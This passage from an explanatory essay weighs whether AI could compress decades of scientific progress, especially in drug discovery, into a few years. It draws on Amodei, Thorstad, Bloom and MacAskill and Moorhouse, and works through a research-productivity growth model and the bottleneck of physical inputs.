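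In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and he later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one or two years away. Proving unsolved theorems was one of the 2024 essay's examples of what powerful AI could do, and mathematics has moved about as fast as the forecast required. In biology, the results from Co-Scientist are well short of that standard. If the forecast's 5 to 10 years began today, they would end between 2031 and 2036, so the slow trials of 2026 neither confirm nor refute it. The forecast is also hard to test because its starting date is a matter of judgment. The number of discoveries as important as CRISPR would be a better early sign than the number of approved drugs, because a discovery may not lead to a drug for many years.

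### Why discoveries get harder

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives several examples of research slowing once the easiest discoveries are gone. In the 1950s, the FDA approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. The cost of a new drug therefore doubled about every nine years. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists (2020) found that research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

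The fall in drug output has other causes besides a shortage of ideas. Regulators now ask for much more evidence than they did in the 1950s. Successful drugs also raise the standard for later ones. The first good treatment for a disease only has to be better than nothing, while zasocitinib had to compete with a similar pill already on sale. Existing medical knowledge can therefore slow further advances even when researchers are as inventive as ever.

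Another economist, Benjamin Jones, has described a different way this happens, called the *burden of knowledge*. The more people know, the longer each new researcher has to study before they can add anything. They can specialise in a smaller area, but then need a larger team to cover the whole problem. Suppose a scientist finishes training at 30 and works until 65. If training took five years longer, that scientist and every one after them would lose a seventh of their career.

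AI can avoid most of this burden because developers can copy a trained model, and the model can read far more widely than any person. Co-Scientist, for example, suggested that a cancer drug might treat liver scarring, connecting two fields that few specialists know equally well.

Reading widely doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier, though. Thorstad argues that easy ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, not the researchers. This is right in the long run, but a system that had read every field could first make the easy connections that specialists had missed.

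### How long does a doubling of effort last?

The equation for the pace of progress represents this difficulty with β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes from Bloom and colleagues an estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy, if λ is 1. Rounding β to 3 gives:

growth of A = α · S · A⁻³

Suppose that technology, A, starts at 1 and grows by 1.25% a year, and that research effort, S, doubles once and then stays constant. Growth doubles at once to 2.5%. But as technology improves, A³ rises and growth falls. When A³ reaches 2, it exactly cancels the extra effort, and growth is back at 1.25%. At that point:

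A = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

Technology is then 26% more advanced than at the start. The table compares this with what happens if effort never doubles:

| Years | Technology, same effort | Growth per year | Technology, doubled effort | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25% | 1.00 | 2.50% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.05% | 1.11 | 1.82% |
| 13 | 1.14 | 0.83% | 1.26 | 1.25% |
| 27 | 1.26 | 0.63% | 1.44 | 0.83% |

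With the extra effort, technology reaches the 26% mark after about 13 years instead of 27, and every later level in half the time too. But growth keeps slowing with or without it. To hold growth at 2.5%, research effort would have to keep growing by about 7.5% a year, doubling again roughly every ten years.

A digital population could grow much faster than that for a while, but laboratories and trials would have to keep growing too.

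### A century of progress in ten years?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after AI systems can do as much research thinking as all human researchers. Using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, they estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. Even in their conservative scenario, the amount of thinking done by AI grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

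If thinking were the only input, that would be far more than enough. To allow for the rest, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research. If thinking rises 100-fold while the physical inputs stay the same, research effort rises by:

100^0.7 ≈ 25

This assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. If σ is 0.5, the same weights give:

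1 / (0.7/100 + 0.3/1) ≈ 3.3

With λ = 0.75, technology that had been growing by 1.25% a year would at first grow by about 14% a year in the first case and 3% in the second. If σ is 0.5, more thinking alone can never raise research effort more than 3.3-fold. Growing ten times as fast takes about 21 times the effort, so even with unlimited thinking, the world would need at least six times as many laboratories, machines and trials.

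So the forecast depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for optimism. AI researchers could reuse old data, simulate some experiments, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful ones. Investors would have strong reasons to fund more laboratories. Progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine made no progress, though that wouldn't help patients.

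MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model, in which researchers do the easily divided work first and more and more of what remains has to happen in sequence. In one version, ten million times as much effort raises growth only from 1.5% a year to about 20%. That is still a more than tenfold increase, but this version leaves out the increasing difficulty of discovery. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear once they include it.

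### Can acceleration last?

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. Rapid growth often slows down. In 1960, a famous model based on a real trend had world population reaching infinity in 2026, but growth slowed soon afterwards.

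Besides ideas getting harder to find, Thorstad points to bottlenecks and physical limits, since transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom can't keep shrinking. It is also doubtful how much more computing power would help. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, researchers have used exponentially more of it, but performance has improved only linearly by the usual measures.

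That last doubt is the weakest, because it depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's chess example shows. A small improvement in predicting which drugs will fail could be worth far more than it looks on a test. The other doubts are good reasons to expect acceleration to end, but they don't indicate when. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of very capable AI seriously, agree that growth of this kind normally levels off, and say that nobody knows at what point it will do so in AI research.

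Thorstad accepts that the increasing difficulty of making discoveries may not greatly slow research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Many useful medicines may be that close. A drug that stops lungs from scarring would not require an AI system vastly more intelligent than a person, and patients would benefit from the drug even if the acceleration that produced it lasted only a few years.
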